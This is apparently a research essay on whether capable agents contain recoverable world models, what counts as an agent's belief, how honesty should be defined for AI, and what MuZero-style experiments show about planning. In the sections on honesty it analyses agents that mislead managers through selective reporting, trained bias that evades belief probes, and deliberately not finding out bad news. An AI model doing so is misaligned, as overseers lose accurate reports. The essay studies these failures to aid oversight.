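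They also tested the recovery procedure on random environments with 20 states and 5 actions. With goals of depth 50, the average error fell from 0.157 for agents that had learned from 500 steps of experience to 0.034 for those that had learned from 10,000. The procedure worked even though every agent failed completely on some goals, which violates the theorem's assumptions. However, these agents already planned with an explicit model, so the experiment shows that an observer can extract such a model from behaviour but doesn't show that an agent without one would acquire it.

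### What the goals have to mention

A state in this theorem is a complete description of the environment. In the warehouse, that includes floor wear, so the theorem assumes the robot is competent at goals that mention all 100 combinations of position and wear. To recover how driving wears the floor, an observer needs a robot that is good at goals such as "drive down aisle six at wear level 3, and have the floor reach level 4 on at most 10 of 50 attempts". No one trains a delivery robot on goals like that, and the theorem gives no reason to expect knowledge of floor wear in a robot whose goals are all about parcels.

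It also assumes that the agent can get from every state to every other, because the bets require the agent to return to $s$ and try again. The theorem therefore doesn't cover a warehouse whose floor wears out, since concrete that has worn from level 3 to level 4 doesn't go back to level 3 unless the robot can resurface it. It also doesn't cover any environment in which the agent can do permanent damage, such as deleting the only copy of a file, although permanent damage is one of the first things an overseer would ask about.

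Real agents don't meet the assumption of uniform competence either. In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) consider deterministic policies based only on the current state and the goal. For any failure rate below 1, a policy of this kind that isn't optimal does worse than that rate allows on some deep enough goal. Lu and colleagues therefore check an agent's model one transition at a time, using goals whose best possible chance of success depends on that transition alone. An agent may be accurate about a critical step, such as logging in to a website, and completely wrong about things its successful plans don't depend on.

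With $n = 101$ and no failures, Lu and colleagues' error bound is about 0.005 for every transition. This is much tighter than 0.07 for a transition with probability 0.5, but still about five times as large as a probability of 0.001. Their procedure takes the true probability as an input and checks whether the agent's choices fit it. An overseer can therefore use it to confirm that an agent is right about something the overseer already knows, but it helps little with questions about what the overseer can't see.

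### Two warehouses and one policy

No improvement to the recovery procedure can make up for goals that leave a variable out. To prove this for the floor, let $x$ be position and $w$ be wear. Suppose that wear doesn't affect movement, so that $P(x' \mid x, w, a) = P(x' \mid x, a)$, and that every goal is about positions and actions only. Suppose also that two warehouses differ only in how their floors wear. In the first, each drive over a spot raises its wear by one level until it reaches the top level. In the second, the floor never wears.

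Take a robot whose policy $\pi$ ignores wear. If $h_t$ is the record of positions and actions up to time $t$ and $g$ is the goal, then from a given starting position the probability of any sequence of actions and positions is

$$\prod_{t} \pi(a_t \mid h_t; g)\, P(x_{t+1} \mid x_t, a_t).$$

Wear appears nowhere in this product, so the robot has the same chance of achieving each goal in both warehouses.

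The best possible chance is also the same in both, because looking at the floor can't raise it. Wear carries no information about where an action will lead. If another robot let wear influence its choices, averaging those choices over the possible levels of wear would give a policy that ignores wear and succeeds equally often.

The first robot therefore has the same failure rate in both warehouses. Any procedure that uses only the policy must return the same estimate $\hat{p}$ of the chance that a drive raises the wear on a spot not yet at the top level. The true value is 1 in the first warehouse and 0 in the second. Since $|1 - \hat{p}| + |0 - \hat{p}| \ge 1$, the estimate is wrong by at least 0.5 in one of them, so its worst-case error is no smaller than that of guessing 0.5 without ever seeing the robot.

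The argument holds for any number of delivery goals, at any depth, and even for a perfect robot. It doesn't require every state to be reachable from every other. The robot might still use floor wear to choose between equally good routes, or represent it without ever acting on it, in which case a probe might find it. But its success at delivering parcels is no evidence that it does either.

Access to the agent's value estimates helps less than one might hope. Letcher, Fellows and colleagues (2026), in *Inverting the Bellman Equation*, study agents that estimate the expected return $Q(s,a,g)$ of each action for each goal. For a given state and action, the unknown transition probabilities form a list $P(s,a)$ with one entry for each possible next state, and the estimates for the different goals form a list $Q(s,a)$. The two lists satisfy the linear equations

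$$M\,P(s,a) = Q(s,a),$$

where $M$ has one row for each goal and one column for each next state. Each entry is the reward in that next state plus the discounted value of carrying on from there. In general, the equations have only one solution if the columns are independent. As with value equivalence, goals that ignore wear can give at most 10 independent columns out of 100.

Letcher and colleagues propose a method called P-learning, which starts from a guess at the transition probabilities and adjusts it until it fits the agent's values. They prove that the simplest version leaves unchanged the part of the guess that those values don't determine. For the delivery robot, it would still produce probabilities for how driving wears the floor, but their division among levels of wear would come from the observer's starting guess.

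An agent has to track variables that affect its future rewards, even if no goal mentions them. In one of Letcher and colleagues' experiments, in an environment called Reacher, a simulated arm learned to reach four target positions. The model they recovered from its values was also accurate about velocities, which the rewards never directly depended on. A policy trained entirely inside that model was nearly optimal at reaching particular angular velocities. This does not contradict the claim above, because the arm's velocity determines where it will be a moment later and so affects future rewards. An overseer can therefore expect a good delivery robot to have learned how its speed and load change, as long as these affect when parcels arrive.

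### How the tests shape what the agent must know

*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) proves versions of these results for agents that see only part of their surroundings, choose partly at random, and do well only on average. In each case, what the agent must represent depends on the family of tasks it performs well on. Nayebi points out that no theorem can show that an agent must distinguish between internal states that its goals never test.

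In the version for partial observation, a test specifies a series of actions and an outcome, and the agent bets on whether the outcome will occur. It bets only once and doesn't have to undo anything, so permanent damage is no longer a problem. Managers could test the robot on whether a strip of floor will reach wear level 8 after a hundred more trips, provided that somebody measures the floor afterwards. A robot that bets well must distinguish between situations that call for different confident bets. However, this test rewards the robot for answering almost the same question the managers want answered. The theorem therefore tells us little here, since it shows only that an agent trained to answer a question well has what it needs to answer it.

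Even these bets don't determine the probabilities. Nayebi constructs two environments in which the best bet on every test is the same although the probabilities differ. For example, a robot could bet the same way whether the strip has a 60% or a 95% chance of failing. To find the probability, the observer has to let the agent choose between betting on the outcome and entering lotteries with known odds. With $K$ evenly spaced lotteries and no regret, the mean squared error is at most $1/(4K^2)$, so ten lotteries give a root-mean-square error of at most 0.05.

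Nayebi also calculates how much an agent loses by forgetting. Suppose the robot stands in the same aisle on two days, having seen the fire door open an hour earlier on one day and shut on the other. If its memory is the same in both cases, it can't bet correctly on the door both times. Suppose the door is at least 90% likely to be open on one day and at most 10% likely on the other. If one test in ten depends on differences like this, a robot that doesn't remember them has an average regret of at least 4.4%. This minimum is proportional to how often such tests come up. If only one test in a million asks about the door, the minimum falls below one part in two million, and the robot gains almost nothing by remembering.

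Even an observer who recovers every transition probability exactly can't answer some questions. Suppose a shelf falls while a robot is working, and managers want to know whether it would have fallen if the robot had taken the other route. The shelf had a 50% chance of falling on either route. If the risk came from a loose bolt that would bring the shelf down whichever route the robot took, the shelf would have fallen anyway. If each route had its own independent risk, the shelf would have had a 50% chance of falling on the other route. The transition probabilities are the same in both cases. Nayebi shows that transition probabilities don't in general determine the answers to such questions, which compare what happened with what would have happened under another action.

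Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, reaches a seemingly stronger conclusion. The theorem allows an observer to recover the true transition probabilities even if all states look the same to the agent, because the goals refer to the true states. The agent bets at the start on how often a hidden transition will occur, then moves at random until it has made enough attempts, and may win without ever finding out. Random movement works only because the agent loses nothing by being slow, and Cifuentes notes that a time penalty might make the result false. The guarantee is also looser for agents that randomise. At depth 101 with no failures, the error bound is about 0.11 for a transition with probability 0.5 and about 0.035 for one with probability 0.001.

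Cifuentes points out that an optimal agent need not know the underlying world if its goals refer only to what it observes. Developers training an agent are in a similar position, because they can reward only what they can measure. In a simulator, they know the hidden state and can set goals about it, but only for features that the simulator includes.

In *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs*, Khetarpal, Comanici and colleagues (2026) prove that a competent planner's policy encodes an accurate model for its affordances, which are combinations of a situation and an action that reliably have the intended result. Their agents choose among larger actions, such as picking up a block. For a robot gripper, this is an affordance when the block is within reach but not when it is across the room. The theorem guarantees only this partial model, so it doesn't cover what happens when the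 robot tries something that tends to go wrong.

Planning with a partial model can also take much less computation. If a task needs one particular sequence of 5 actions and the agent considers 20 actions at each step, random search takes 3.2 million attempts on average. If the model covers only the 4 actions that matter, it takes 1,024. Khetarpal and colleagues compared the two approaches using a language model that predicted the results of moving three blocks on a table. When the search considered all actions, it reached its limit of four simulations without finding a reward. When it considered only affordances, it needed 2.75 simulations on average. The test was small, with four runs, and relied on hand-written hints about what counts as an affordance. Still, planning worked better when the language model made no predictions about the other actions, even though it could have.

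### Recovering a model and giving an answer

When Richens, Abel and colleagues write that an agent contains a world model, they mean that its policy determines one. They add that the theorem doesn't show that the agent uses the model to plan, or establish what the agent knows in any deeper sense. A map of a town determines the shortest route past all its churches, but someone still has to work it out. Similarly, an agent's policy may determine a transition probability that the agent has never computed. Reporting that probability honestly would then require deriving it, because the agent would have no stored answer to read out.

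Recovering the full model can take a lot of work. The warehouse with 100 states has 20,000 transitions to recover. With 50 attempts per bet, trying every threshold takes 50 bets per transition, or a million in all. Searching for the threshold by halving the range takes about 6 bets per transition, or 120,000 in all. Each bet also describes a complicated goal, since 50 attempts can succeed and fail in more than $10^{15}$ different orders. Cifuentes shows that goals with only two lists are enough, and these are much simpler to state. Some questions concern only a single transition, and answering them would take only a few bets.

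But overseers seldom ask about a single step. Predicting the warehouse's state in five years means running the one-step model through about 365,000 trips. With 100 states this is easy, because repeatedly squaring the transition table covers all the trips in a few dozen multiplications. If each of the 10 positions has its own level of wear, there are $10^{11}$ states and the full table would have more than $10^{22}$ entries. The robot would then have to simulate the trips one by one, many times over, or find a shortcut.

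Small errors in the one-step model also add up. If a shelf tips over on one trip in a thousand, the chance of at least one fallen shelf in 1,000 trips is 63%. The error bound at depth 101 allows estimates from 0 to about 0.0055 for a single trip. Over 1,000 trips, these estimates imply anything from no chance of a fallen shelf to a 99.6% chance.

An agent with an explicit model can do this calculation itself, if it has the time. The calculation is harder for an agent whose model exists only in its policy, because the information about a transition is spread across what the agent would do under many goals, most of which no one has given it. To report the transition's probability, the agent would have to work out how it would act under each goal and combine the results, much as an outside observer would.

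## Whether an agent has a belief about a question it has never worked out

Suppose the robot has everything it needs to estimate the floor wear but has never made the estimate, and a manager asks for its honest opinion. If the robot already has a belief about the wear, honesty means reporting that belief. If it doesn't, it has to form one first, so its answer can't misreport an earlier belief. Philosophers have faced the same problem with people, who seem to believe far more than they could have stored in memory.

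### Beliefs without a stored representation

People seem to believe some things they have never considered, such as Daniel Dennett's example that zebras in the wild don't wear overcoats. Nearly everyone would agree with this at once, and it sounds odd to say they didn't believe it a minute earlier. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006), philosophers usually handle such cases by distinguishing explicit from implicit belief. A person believes something explicitly if their mind contains a representation with that content, and implicitly if they believe it without one. Dennett suggests that people implicitly believe whatever they could swiftly derive from their explicit beliefs. Someone who has stored the fact that there are eight planets would then also believe that there are fewer than nine, fewer than ten, and so on.

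People can't have stored all of these separately. In *Representational Realism and the Problem of Tacit Belief*, Schwitzgebel (2025) imagines a woman who knows what beer is in her fridge. If nine features of the beer, such as its brand, price and location, can each vary in ten ways, she has about a billion closely related beliefs about it. Storing even 1% of them would take ten million representations.

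But a test of swift derivability counts too many things as beliefs. A number is divisible by 3 only if the sum of its digits is. The digits of 112 add up to 4, so 112 is not divisible by 3. Anyone who knows the rule can derive this in seconds, yet Schwitzgebel thinks that most people don't believe it, and are only disposed to believe it, until they do the sum. In 1994, Robert Audi distinguished dispositional beliefs from dispositions to believe. A dispositional belief is one that a person already has but isn't thinking about, such as a sleeping person's belief that plaid ties are hideous. A disposition to believe is a readiness to form a new belief when the question comes up.

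The boundary is blurred because how swiftly the robot can reach an answer is a matter of degree, but some of its answers fall clearly on one side. If it has recorded that a shelf holds 12 parcels, we may as well say it believes the shelf holds fewer than 50. An estimate of floor wear that draws on thousands of trips is further from a stored belief than the sum about 112 is, and the robot is at most disposed to form a belief about the wear.

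Schwitzgebel doubts that the distinction between stored and derived beliefs is real even in people. No evidence from cognitive science supports a sharp division, and response times would hardly reveal one, since they also depend on how long it takes to process the words. He adds that the distinction has no practical importance. But it has some for overseers of AI systems, because it affects how much work an answer takes, and developers can at least measure how much computation a system does before it replies.

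How much an agent stores also depends on the format. Moving a mountain on a map automatically changes its distance from every town, whereas a list of sentences about distances has to be updated line by line. The robot's map of the warehouse likewise determines the distance between any two shelves, although the robot has never measured most of these distances. It's debatable whether the distances are stored, but the robot can report any of them after one quick measurement on the map. The map doesn't determine floor wear in the same way.

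Some philosophers think an agent can have a belief without representing it. Dennett discussed a chess program that nearly always tries to get its queen out early, though nothing in the program represents that rule or would let anyone derive it quickly. *On Being Inexplicit* (Chandler, 2000) describes Dennett's position as the claim that beliefs need not be internal states that cause behaviour. On such a view, the recovery theorems come close to showing that a capable agent believes the transition probabilities, since its behaviour fits them. But a reporter would have no representation of such a belief to translate. The chess program could describe its habit only by analysing its own games, as an observer could after watching a hundred of them.

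A view based on behaviour doesn't give the robot a belief about the floor either. The dispositions that philosophers usually cite are agreeing with a statement, showing surprise if it turns out false, and relying on it when carrying out plans. A robot that ignores the wear doesn't rely on any particular level of wear and wouldn't be surprised by any. The only disposition left is what it would say if a manager asked. The robot may be an in-between case, where it isn't quite right to say either that it has the belief or that it lacks it. Schwitzgebel's earlier paper, *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief*, defends a dispositional view partly because it allows for such cases.

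### Facts not worth believing

The robot's lack of a belief is not a failure of reasoning. Gilbert Harman argued in 1986 that people need not believe everything that follows from their beliefs. He proposed that "one should not clutter one's mind with trivialities", because time and memory are limited. Jane Friedman made the principle more exact in 2018. *In Defense of Clutter* (Balcerak Jackson, DiDomenico and Lota, 2022) explains that she calls a subject junk for a person if beliefs about it would serve none of that person's interests. On her principle, people should not believe anything about a junk subject, however good their evidence. So a robot that cares only about parcels should have no beliefs about floor wear.

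In one of Friedman's later examples, you have about an hour to count the windows of the Chrysler Building. You also have all the information you need to estimate how many miles you have jogged this year, but Friedman says you shouldn't do it then, because you would lose count of the windows.

Balcerak Jackson and colleagues think the principle applies to asking questions, not to answering them. Suppose you believe that it will rain, and that if it rains your neighbour will take an umbrella to work. You don't care whether the neighbour takes one, but another neighbour pesters you about it, and now the question is on your mind. Surely you may then conclude that your neighbour will take an umbrella. At most, someone could criticise you for letting the question distract you.

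An overseer is much like the neighbour who pesters you, since the overseer asks the robot questions that matter to someone else. But as Balcerak Jackson and colleagues stress, you can answer the question about the umbrella almost without effort. Estimating floor wear from thousands of trips is more like working out the year's jogging in the middle of the count. To do it, the robot would have to deliver fewer parcels or use more computing power.

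Clutter avoidance explains why a rational agent would lack many of the answers its overseers want, but it doesn't excuse the agent for lacking them. Balcerak Jackson and colleagues point out in a note that Friedman's principle doesn't allow for moral reasons to form a belief that the believer has no interest in. If your driving may be wearing through a floor with people below it, you have a moral reason to check, whether or not you care about the floor.

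### Honesty as the agent's best guess

The most exact account of what the robot should say comes from Friedl and colleagues, who define an honest answer as the agent's best guess under its own model. Write $Y$ for the thing the question is about, $o$ for what the agent observes, and $\mathcal{M}^A$ for its model. The answer $y$ is honest if, for every other possible value $\hat{y}$,

$$\Pr\nolimits_{\mathcal{M}^A}(Y = y \mid o) \;\ge\; \Pr\nolimits_{\mathcal{M}^A}(Y = \hat{y} \mid o).$$

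A truthful answer, by contrast, gives the real value. Friedl and colleagues illustrate the difference with a football referee who must decide whether a player is offside and relies on linesmen who are right 99% of the time. If the linesmen make a mistake and the referee follows them, the call is honest but not truthful. A second referee wrongly thinks someone has bribed the linesmen and overrules a correct report. This call is also honest, because it matches what the referee believes.

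The definition works best for stored answers. If the robot has computed a 90% chance that aisle six is blocked, its honest answer is "blocked". Even then, a single best guess can leave out a lot. Suppose the robot has computed a 40% chance that a strip of floor is at wear level 2, a 30% chance that it is at level 7 and a 30% chance that it is at level 8. If a manager asks for the level, the honest answer is 2. If the manager asks whether the level is at least 7, the honest answer is yes, because the chance is 60%. These answers contradict each other, though both meet the definition.

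Friedl and colleagues acknowledge that the manager might instead want to know the probability of each level, the expected level (5.3), or whether the robot takes any level to be the actual one. Each reading would need its own definition of honesty. They chose the best guess partly because current language models mostly make plain assertions and don't report probabilities.

The definition is harder to apply to answers that the agent could derive but hasn't. The formula gives the value that follows from the agent's model and observations, even if the agent has never calculated it. For example, a third referee has a recording of the play but no time to study it. The recording is one of the referee's observations, so under the definition the honest call is the one it supports. If the referee relies on the linesmen and the recording supports the opposite call, the referee's answer fails the definition,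 even though the referee said what they thought. Friedl and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that agents make optimal use of their models.

Without the assumption of optimal use, there are two ways to apply the definition. The first is to take it literally, which counts every slip in a calculation as dishonest, so honesty would take a great deal of effort. The second is to require only that agents report the conclusions they have reached. Honesty then takes little effort again, but it no longer requires any care in reaching a conclusion.

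The robot may still have an honest best guess when an answer is missing, as with the fire door it has never been near. But if its model has no variable for floor wear, the probability in the formula doesn't exist, which is why Friedl and colleagues set this case aside. The robot could add a variable for wear when the manager asks, but it would then have to decide how likely each level of wear was at the start and how driving changes it. Different reasonable decisions would lead to different best guesses.

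Friedl and colleagues' impossibility theorem concerns a different obstacle, since its agent has a best guess but may not report it. If training doesn't favour one capable agent over another, and the evaluator would make mistakes in some situation outside training, then training may produce an agent that gives the answers the evaluator would believe.

### Two sound estimates of the same floor

Suppose the managers resurface any strip with more than 5 mm of wear, and the robot can estimate the wear in two ways. It can multiply the number of times it has driven over the strip by the usual wear per trip, which gives 4 mm. Or it can infer the wear from how much its wheels slip there, which gives 6 mm. Both methods are sound, and the robot has used neither before the manager asks. It would be arbitrary to say that the robot had believed either 4 mm or 6 mm all along.

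A defender of the formal definition can reply that the robot's belief was whatever the best use of all its information would give. If the errors of the two methods are independent, with a typical size of 1 mm for the first and 2 mm for the second, and the robot has no other evidence, the best estimate weights each result by the inverse square of its error:

$$\frac{4/1^2 + 6/2^2}{1/1^2 + 1/2^2} = \frac{5.5}{1.25} = 4.4 \text{ mm}.$$

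If the error sizes are swapped, so that the second method is the more accurate one, the best estimate is 5.6 mm and the strip needs a new surface. The errors may also be correlated, for instance because both methods use the same faulty record of load weights. With a correlation of 0.5 and the original error sizes, the best estimate is exactly 4 mm, and the slip adds nothing. So the robot has to estimate the errors and their correlation before it can combine the results. If its model doesn't settle these, no single answer follows from it. If the model does settle them, 4.4 mm is a good standard for judging the robot's answer. But the robot has never taken 4.4 mm to be the wear, so the number shows the managers what the robot ought to conclude, not what it believes.

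Audi's distinction between having a belief and being disposed to form one describes the situation better. Someone who believes both that the wear is 4 mm and that it is 6 mm has contradictory beliefs. But an agent can, without contradiction, be disposed to believe 4 mm if it starts from its trips and 6 mm if it starts from its wheels. The wording of a question may determine where it starts: "How much traffic has that strip taken?" may lead it to start from its trips, and "Is it getting slippery?" from its wheels. Language models sometimes give inconsistent answers when people reword a question.

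An answer can therefore mislead without contradicting any belief. Suppose a strip is exactly at the limit and the robot has three methods with independent errors, each equally likely to come out too high or too low. If the robot picks one method in advance, it reports the strip as under the limit half the time. If it tries one method after another until a result falls under the limit, and reports only that result, it reports the strip as under the limit seven times in eight, using only numbers it really calculated.

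In that case the robot has also calculated the higher numbers it leaves out, so an overseer who can inspect its computation might find them. Training could produce a bias that is harder to detect. If managers give lower ratings to reports of worn floors, training will favour whichever method tends to give lower figures. The robot may then always count trips and never look at slip. It never calculates 6 mm and sincerely reports the result it reached, so a probe for conflicts between its words and its beliefs would find none.

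The commenter under *How likely is a random AGI to be honest?* argued that a deceiver must work out the correct answer before it can depart from it. That is true of a robot that avoids the slip method because it expects bad news, since it must already have some idea of what the slip would show, but not of one that has simply learned to count trips. Many people would call the second robot biased rather than dishonest, which seems right, but it still misleads its managers. Training it to report what it believes would change nothing. Checking its estimates against real measurements would help, at least for the parts of the floor the managers can measure.

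### Saying "I have not worked that out"

An honest agent can report the answers it has stored and say "I have not worked that out" about the rest, without calculating anything. This takes almost no effort and is far better than a confident guess, because it tells the managers where they need to look. Friedl and colleagues' set-up doesn't allow this response, since every answer has to name a value. But on one of their other readings, the manager is asking whether there is any value that the robot believes to be the actual one, and the robot can honestly answer no.

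The reply preserves the claim that honesty takes little effort, but weakens it. The original argument was attractive because it suggested that overseers could learn what a capable agent knows about the world with hardly any effort. If the agent has stored 10 of the 100 answers they want, they easily get those 10 and a list of 90 open questions. The agent also has to be able to tell which answers it has stored. That is easy for a robot that keeps written records, but a neural network would have to keep track of this as well, and its task may give it no reason to do so.

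A more helpful robot would say that it hasn't worked out the wear but could estimate it from its trip records in ten minutes, probably to within 1 mm. The managers could then decide whether the estimate was worth the delay. They could also ask for the slip method, or tell the robot to settle on its methods before it sees any results. All of this takes effort, including predicting how long a calculation will take and how accurate it will be, which is itself a small calculation.

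A robot may also gain by leaving questions open. Suppose there is an even chance that a strip is over the limit, and the robot loses the equivalent of 20 parcels whenever it reports a strip that is. If it always reports its findings honestly, it will lose 10 parcels on average by finding out, and nothing by saying that it hasn't worked out the answer. In the earlier examples, information could never make the robot worse off, because it could ignore what it learned. An honest robot has to report a strip it knows is over the limit, so it does better by not finding out. The managers could remove this advantage by penalising "I have not worked that out" as well, but the robot would then have a reason to give them a number quickly, whether or not it had worked it out properly.

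## Experiments on planning in game-playing agents and in people

An honest agent might have to answer "I have not worked that out" to anywhere from a few to nearly all of its overseers' questions. The theorems show what an agent can leave out of its world model and still plan well, but not how much real planners omit. Games are convenient for testing this because an experimenter can restart a game from any position and compare an agent's predictions with what happens. Psychologists have run similar tests on people solving mazes.

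### How MuZero learns to plan

MuZero is a natural test case because its training doesn't reward it for predicting what it will see next. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) describes three functions that learn together. The representation function turns the board or screen into a hidden state, which is a list of numbers. The dynamics function takes a hidden state and a possible action, and returns a reward and the next hidden state. The prediction function takes a hidden state and returns a value (the reward still to come) and a policy prior (how likely MuZero is to choose each action). Before each move, a tree search uses these functions to try out many sequences of actions without playing them in the real game.

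In training, MuZero takes a short stretch of recorded play, runs its model through the same actions, and compares the predictions with the record. Apart from a term that keeps the network's weights small, the loss is

$$\ell_t = \sum_{k=0}^{K}\left[\ell^{r}(u_{t+k}, r_t^k) + \ell^{v}(z_{t+k}, v_t^k) + \ell^{p}(\pi_{t+k}, p_t^k)\right].$$

$K$ is the length of the stretch, five steps in the original experiments. The model predicts the reward $r$, the value $v$ and the policy $p$. The targets are the reward $u$ that MuZero received, an estimate $z$ of the return that followed, and the share $\pi$ of the search that went to each action. No term compares a prediction with the next screen. Schrittwieser and colleagues point out that the hidden state need not contain enough information to redraw the screen, and need not match the true state of the game.

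This was enough for MuZero to match AlphaZero, an earlier DeepMind program that was given the rules, at Go, chess and shogi. On 57 Atari video games, its median score was 2,041% on a scale where human testers score 100%.

He, Moerland and colleagues (2023), in *What model does MuZero learn?*, tested how well such a model predicts reward, which it was trained to do. They trained 30 agents on Cart Pole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, 30 on Lunar Lander and 20 on the Atari game Breakout. They then gave each agent's model a sequence of actions, added up the discounted rewards it predicted, and compared the total with what the same actions produced in the real game. Because the test compared only rewards, it doesn't show whether the models can predict side effects.

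The errors were close to zero for one or two steps but grew with the horizon, even when the actions came from the agent's own policy and the horizon was no longer than the stretches used in training (ten steps in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, five in Breakout). He and colleagues also ranked all 256 possible action sequences of a fixed length in each game (eight actions in Cart Pole, four in the other two). The model's errors were larger for sequences the agent was less likely to take. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, models from early in training also made large errors about the better policies that the same agents adopted later.

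With a perfectly value-equivalent model, the warehouse managers could predict how many parcels the robot would deliver under any rule they proposed. MuZero's models could not predict this kind of result reliably for rules far from the agent's usual behavior. This may be partly due to the training objective. Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues (2025) show in *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models* that the family of losses that includes MuZero's does not always recover the correct model and value function when used in the normal way. They propose corrections, so later agents of this kind may do better.

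### Asking what would have happened otherwise

After an accident, overseers often ask an agent what would have happened if it had acted differently. An experiment by Jinke He and colleagues bears on whether the agent's world model can answer this. They made MuZero's search ignore the policy prior and treat all actions as equally promising, and they replaced its value estimates with random play inside the model. The search then failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout. It worked somewhat in Cart Pole, but much worse than the same search with a perfect simulator. When they restored the prior, planning with the learned model did better than the prior alone in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, but not in Breakout. The prior seems to help partly by keeping the search among familiar actions, where the model is accurate.

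The search formula shows how strong this effect can be. At each step, MuZero tries the action $a$ with the highest

$$Q(z,a) + c\,\pi(a \mid z)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(z,b)}}{1 + N(z,a)},$$

where $z$ is the hidden state, $Q$ is the estimated value of the action, $\pi$ is its probability under the prior, $N$ counts how often the search has tried it, and $c$ is nearly constant. Suppose there are two actions with equal values of $Q$, and the prior gives them 99% and 1%. After $n$ tries of the likely action, the unlikely one comes out ahead only if $0.01 > 0.99/(1+n)$, which means that $n$ must exceed 98. MuZero's Atari agents used 50 simulations per search, so a search like this would end without trying the unlikely action once.

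Suppose a warehouse robot that plans like MuZero damages a shelf in aisle six, and a manager asks what would have happened if it had taken the loading ramp. If the prior for the ramp was 1%, the robot probably has no stored answer. It can now simulate taking the ramp, but its model is least reliable for actions the robot seldom takes. The model will still produce a number, without any estimate of its error. That number is only an amount of reward, so the manager can't use it to learn whether the ramp would have held the robot's weight, unless a collapse would have delayed parcels and so lowered the reward.

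Overseers are most likely to ask about alternatives when an agent has done something they dislike, and the alternative they have in mind may well be one the agent was never inclined to choose. They could improve the answers by making the agent practise other actions, but its deliveries would be worse while it practised.

All three games were small, deterministic and fully visible, and He and colleagues warn that their results don't carry over directly to agents with additional training targets. An agent with many different tasks would practise more kinds of action, so its model should be accurate over a wider range. But if accuracy depends on practice, adding tasks would improve it only for actions that some task gives the agent a reason to try.

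### Learning about a change in one place

Overseers also want to know what follows from news, such as the closure of a loading bay. In *Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods*, Wan, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues (2022) improved a test of whether an agent can work this out. MuZero had failed an earlier version in 2020. The agent can end an episode at either of two places. At first, the reward is 4 at one and 2 at the other, and the agent trains throughout the environment and learns that it should usually head for the first. Then the first place's reward drops to 1, and the agent trains only in a small zone around it, which it cannot leave without ending the episode. If the agent combines the new reward with what it already learned about the rest of the environment, it should start heading for the second place from everywhere outside the zone.

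Wan and colleagues ran this test on PlaNet and DreamerV2, two agents that learned to control a simulated arm from images, and neither adapted. Training on their old experience made them overestimate the reduced reward. When the researchers cleared the old data, DreamerV2 learned the new reward correctly but forgot the rewards in the rest of the environment. Both agents learn to reconstruct images, so MuZero's narrow training targets can't fully explain its earlier failure.

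Some much simpler agents in the study show that an agent can have information without using it. Two of them had the same kind of model, a table of each action's result and reward. One kept recalculating the values of states picked at random from the whole environment, and it adapted. The other recalculated only the value of the state it was in. It could have worked out from its table that the second place was now better, but it never did the calculation, and it spent most of the evaluation moving back and forth without getting any reward. This agent could have derived the answer but hadn't stored it, whereas DreamerV2 had once had the information but was missing the answer after the researchers cleared its data.

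Another simple agent predicted two steps ahead by assuming it would keep behaving as before. When the best behaviour changed, its predictions for the places it no longer visited still assumed the old behaviour. Such a model can be accurate about everything the agent does but still mislead anyone who wants to know what else the agent could do.

The agents in this test were not told that the reward had changed, whereas Richens and Everitt's theorem about adaptable agents assumes that the agent knows what has changed. An agent has an easier task if its overseers can tell it about the closure. PlaNet and DreamerV2 are also several years old. Wan and colleagues built a simple agent with a linear model that did adapt, though their neural-network version did not. The study shows that an agent can perform well on a task without drawing conclusions its experience supports, but not how often current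 agents fail in this way.

### What a decoder can recover from an agent

DreamerV2's world model learns by reproducing the images it receives. Schrittwieser and colleagues regard this as a weakness, because such models devote most of their capacity to detail that may not matter for planning. That detail can still be useful to overseers if what they ask about is visible in the images.

Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024) combined the two approaches in *Demystifying MuZero Planning*. They trained MuZero agents on small-board Go, Gomoku, Breakout, Ms. Pacman and Pong, and added a decoder that learned to redraw the board or screen from the hidden state. The redrawn boards were accurate. The Atari screens were mostly right in outline, but the ghosts in Ms. Pacman were blurred and the ball in Breakout was missing. The pictures got worse as the model predicted further ahead, especially for small moving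 objects and the displayed score.

The agents still played well. In Go, errors in the predicted values partly cancelled out when the search averaged over many positions, and in Gomoku and Pong the errors stayed within limits. In Gomoku, the search also explored positions beyond the end of the game, where the predicted values stayed accurate for about ten steps. Performance fell in Breakout and Ms. Pacman, but only when the search ran thousands of simulations per move.

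Overseers should be careful with such decoded pictures, because something can be missing from the picture and still be present in the model. The ball was missing here, yet the agent averaged 359 points in Breakout, which it could hardly have done without tracking the ball. A ball covers very few pixels, so leaving it out adds little to a decoder's error.

The opposite mistake is also possible. Guei and colleagues trained the decoder together with the agent, so the decoder may have caused the hidden state to keep details it would otherwise have dropped. They varied the weight of redrawing in training. The redrawn Breakout screens were mostly wrong at low weights and much better at high ones, while the agents' average scores stayed between 331 and 384 with no clear trend. Agents of roughly equal skill therefore differed a good deal in what the decoder could recover from them, although some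 of that difference may come from the decoder, which a higher weight also trains harder.

A cleaner test keeps the decoder from influencing the agent. *Bootstrap Latent-Predictive Representations for Multitask Reinforcement Learning* (2020) had an agent move at random around a small room without reward, and trained its memory only on prediction. A separate decoder could read the position of a red cube from this memory, and with the paper's own training method it could still do so long after the agent had looked away. So an agent can store a fact that no task requires. Remembering the cube presumably helped the agent predict what it would see when it turned round again, but keeping track of slow damage to a floor wouldn't help in this way.

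Prediction doesn't always have this effect. *Improving World Models using Deep Supervision with Linear Probes* (2025) describes a network that learned to predict its own next hidden state in a game. Researchers could decode features outside its training loss no better than they could from an untrained network. When they also trained it to make the player's height, speed and angle easy to decode, other features became easier to decode too.

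The most direct evidence about what a capable agent forgets comes from *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*, in which Wijmans, Savva and colleagues (2023) trained simulated agents to reach a given point in an unfamiliar house, sensing only their own movement. The agents succeeded 95% of the time. A decoder that couldn't influence the agent then drew a floor plan from its memory. The plan overlapped the true one by 32.5% on average, compared with 12.5% when the decoder used the memory of an untrained agent led along the same path. A second agent that started with the first one's memory took much shorter routes, about 85% as efficient as the best possible ones, compared with 63% for the first agent.

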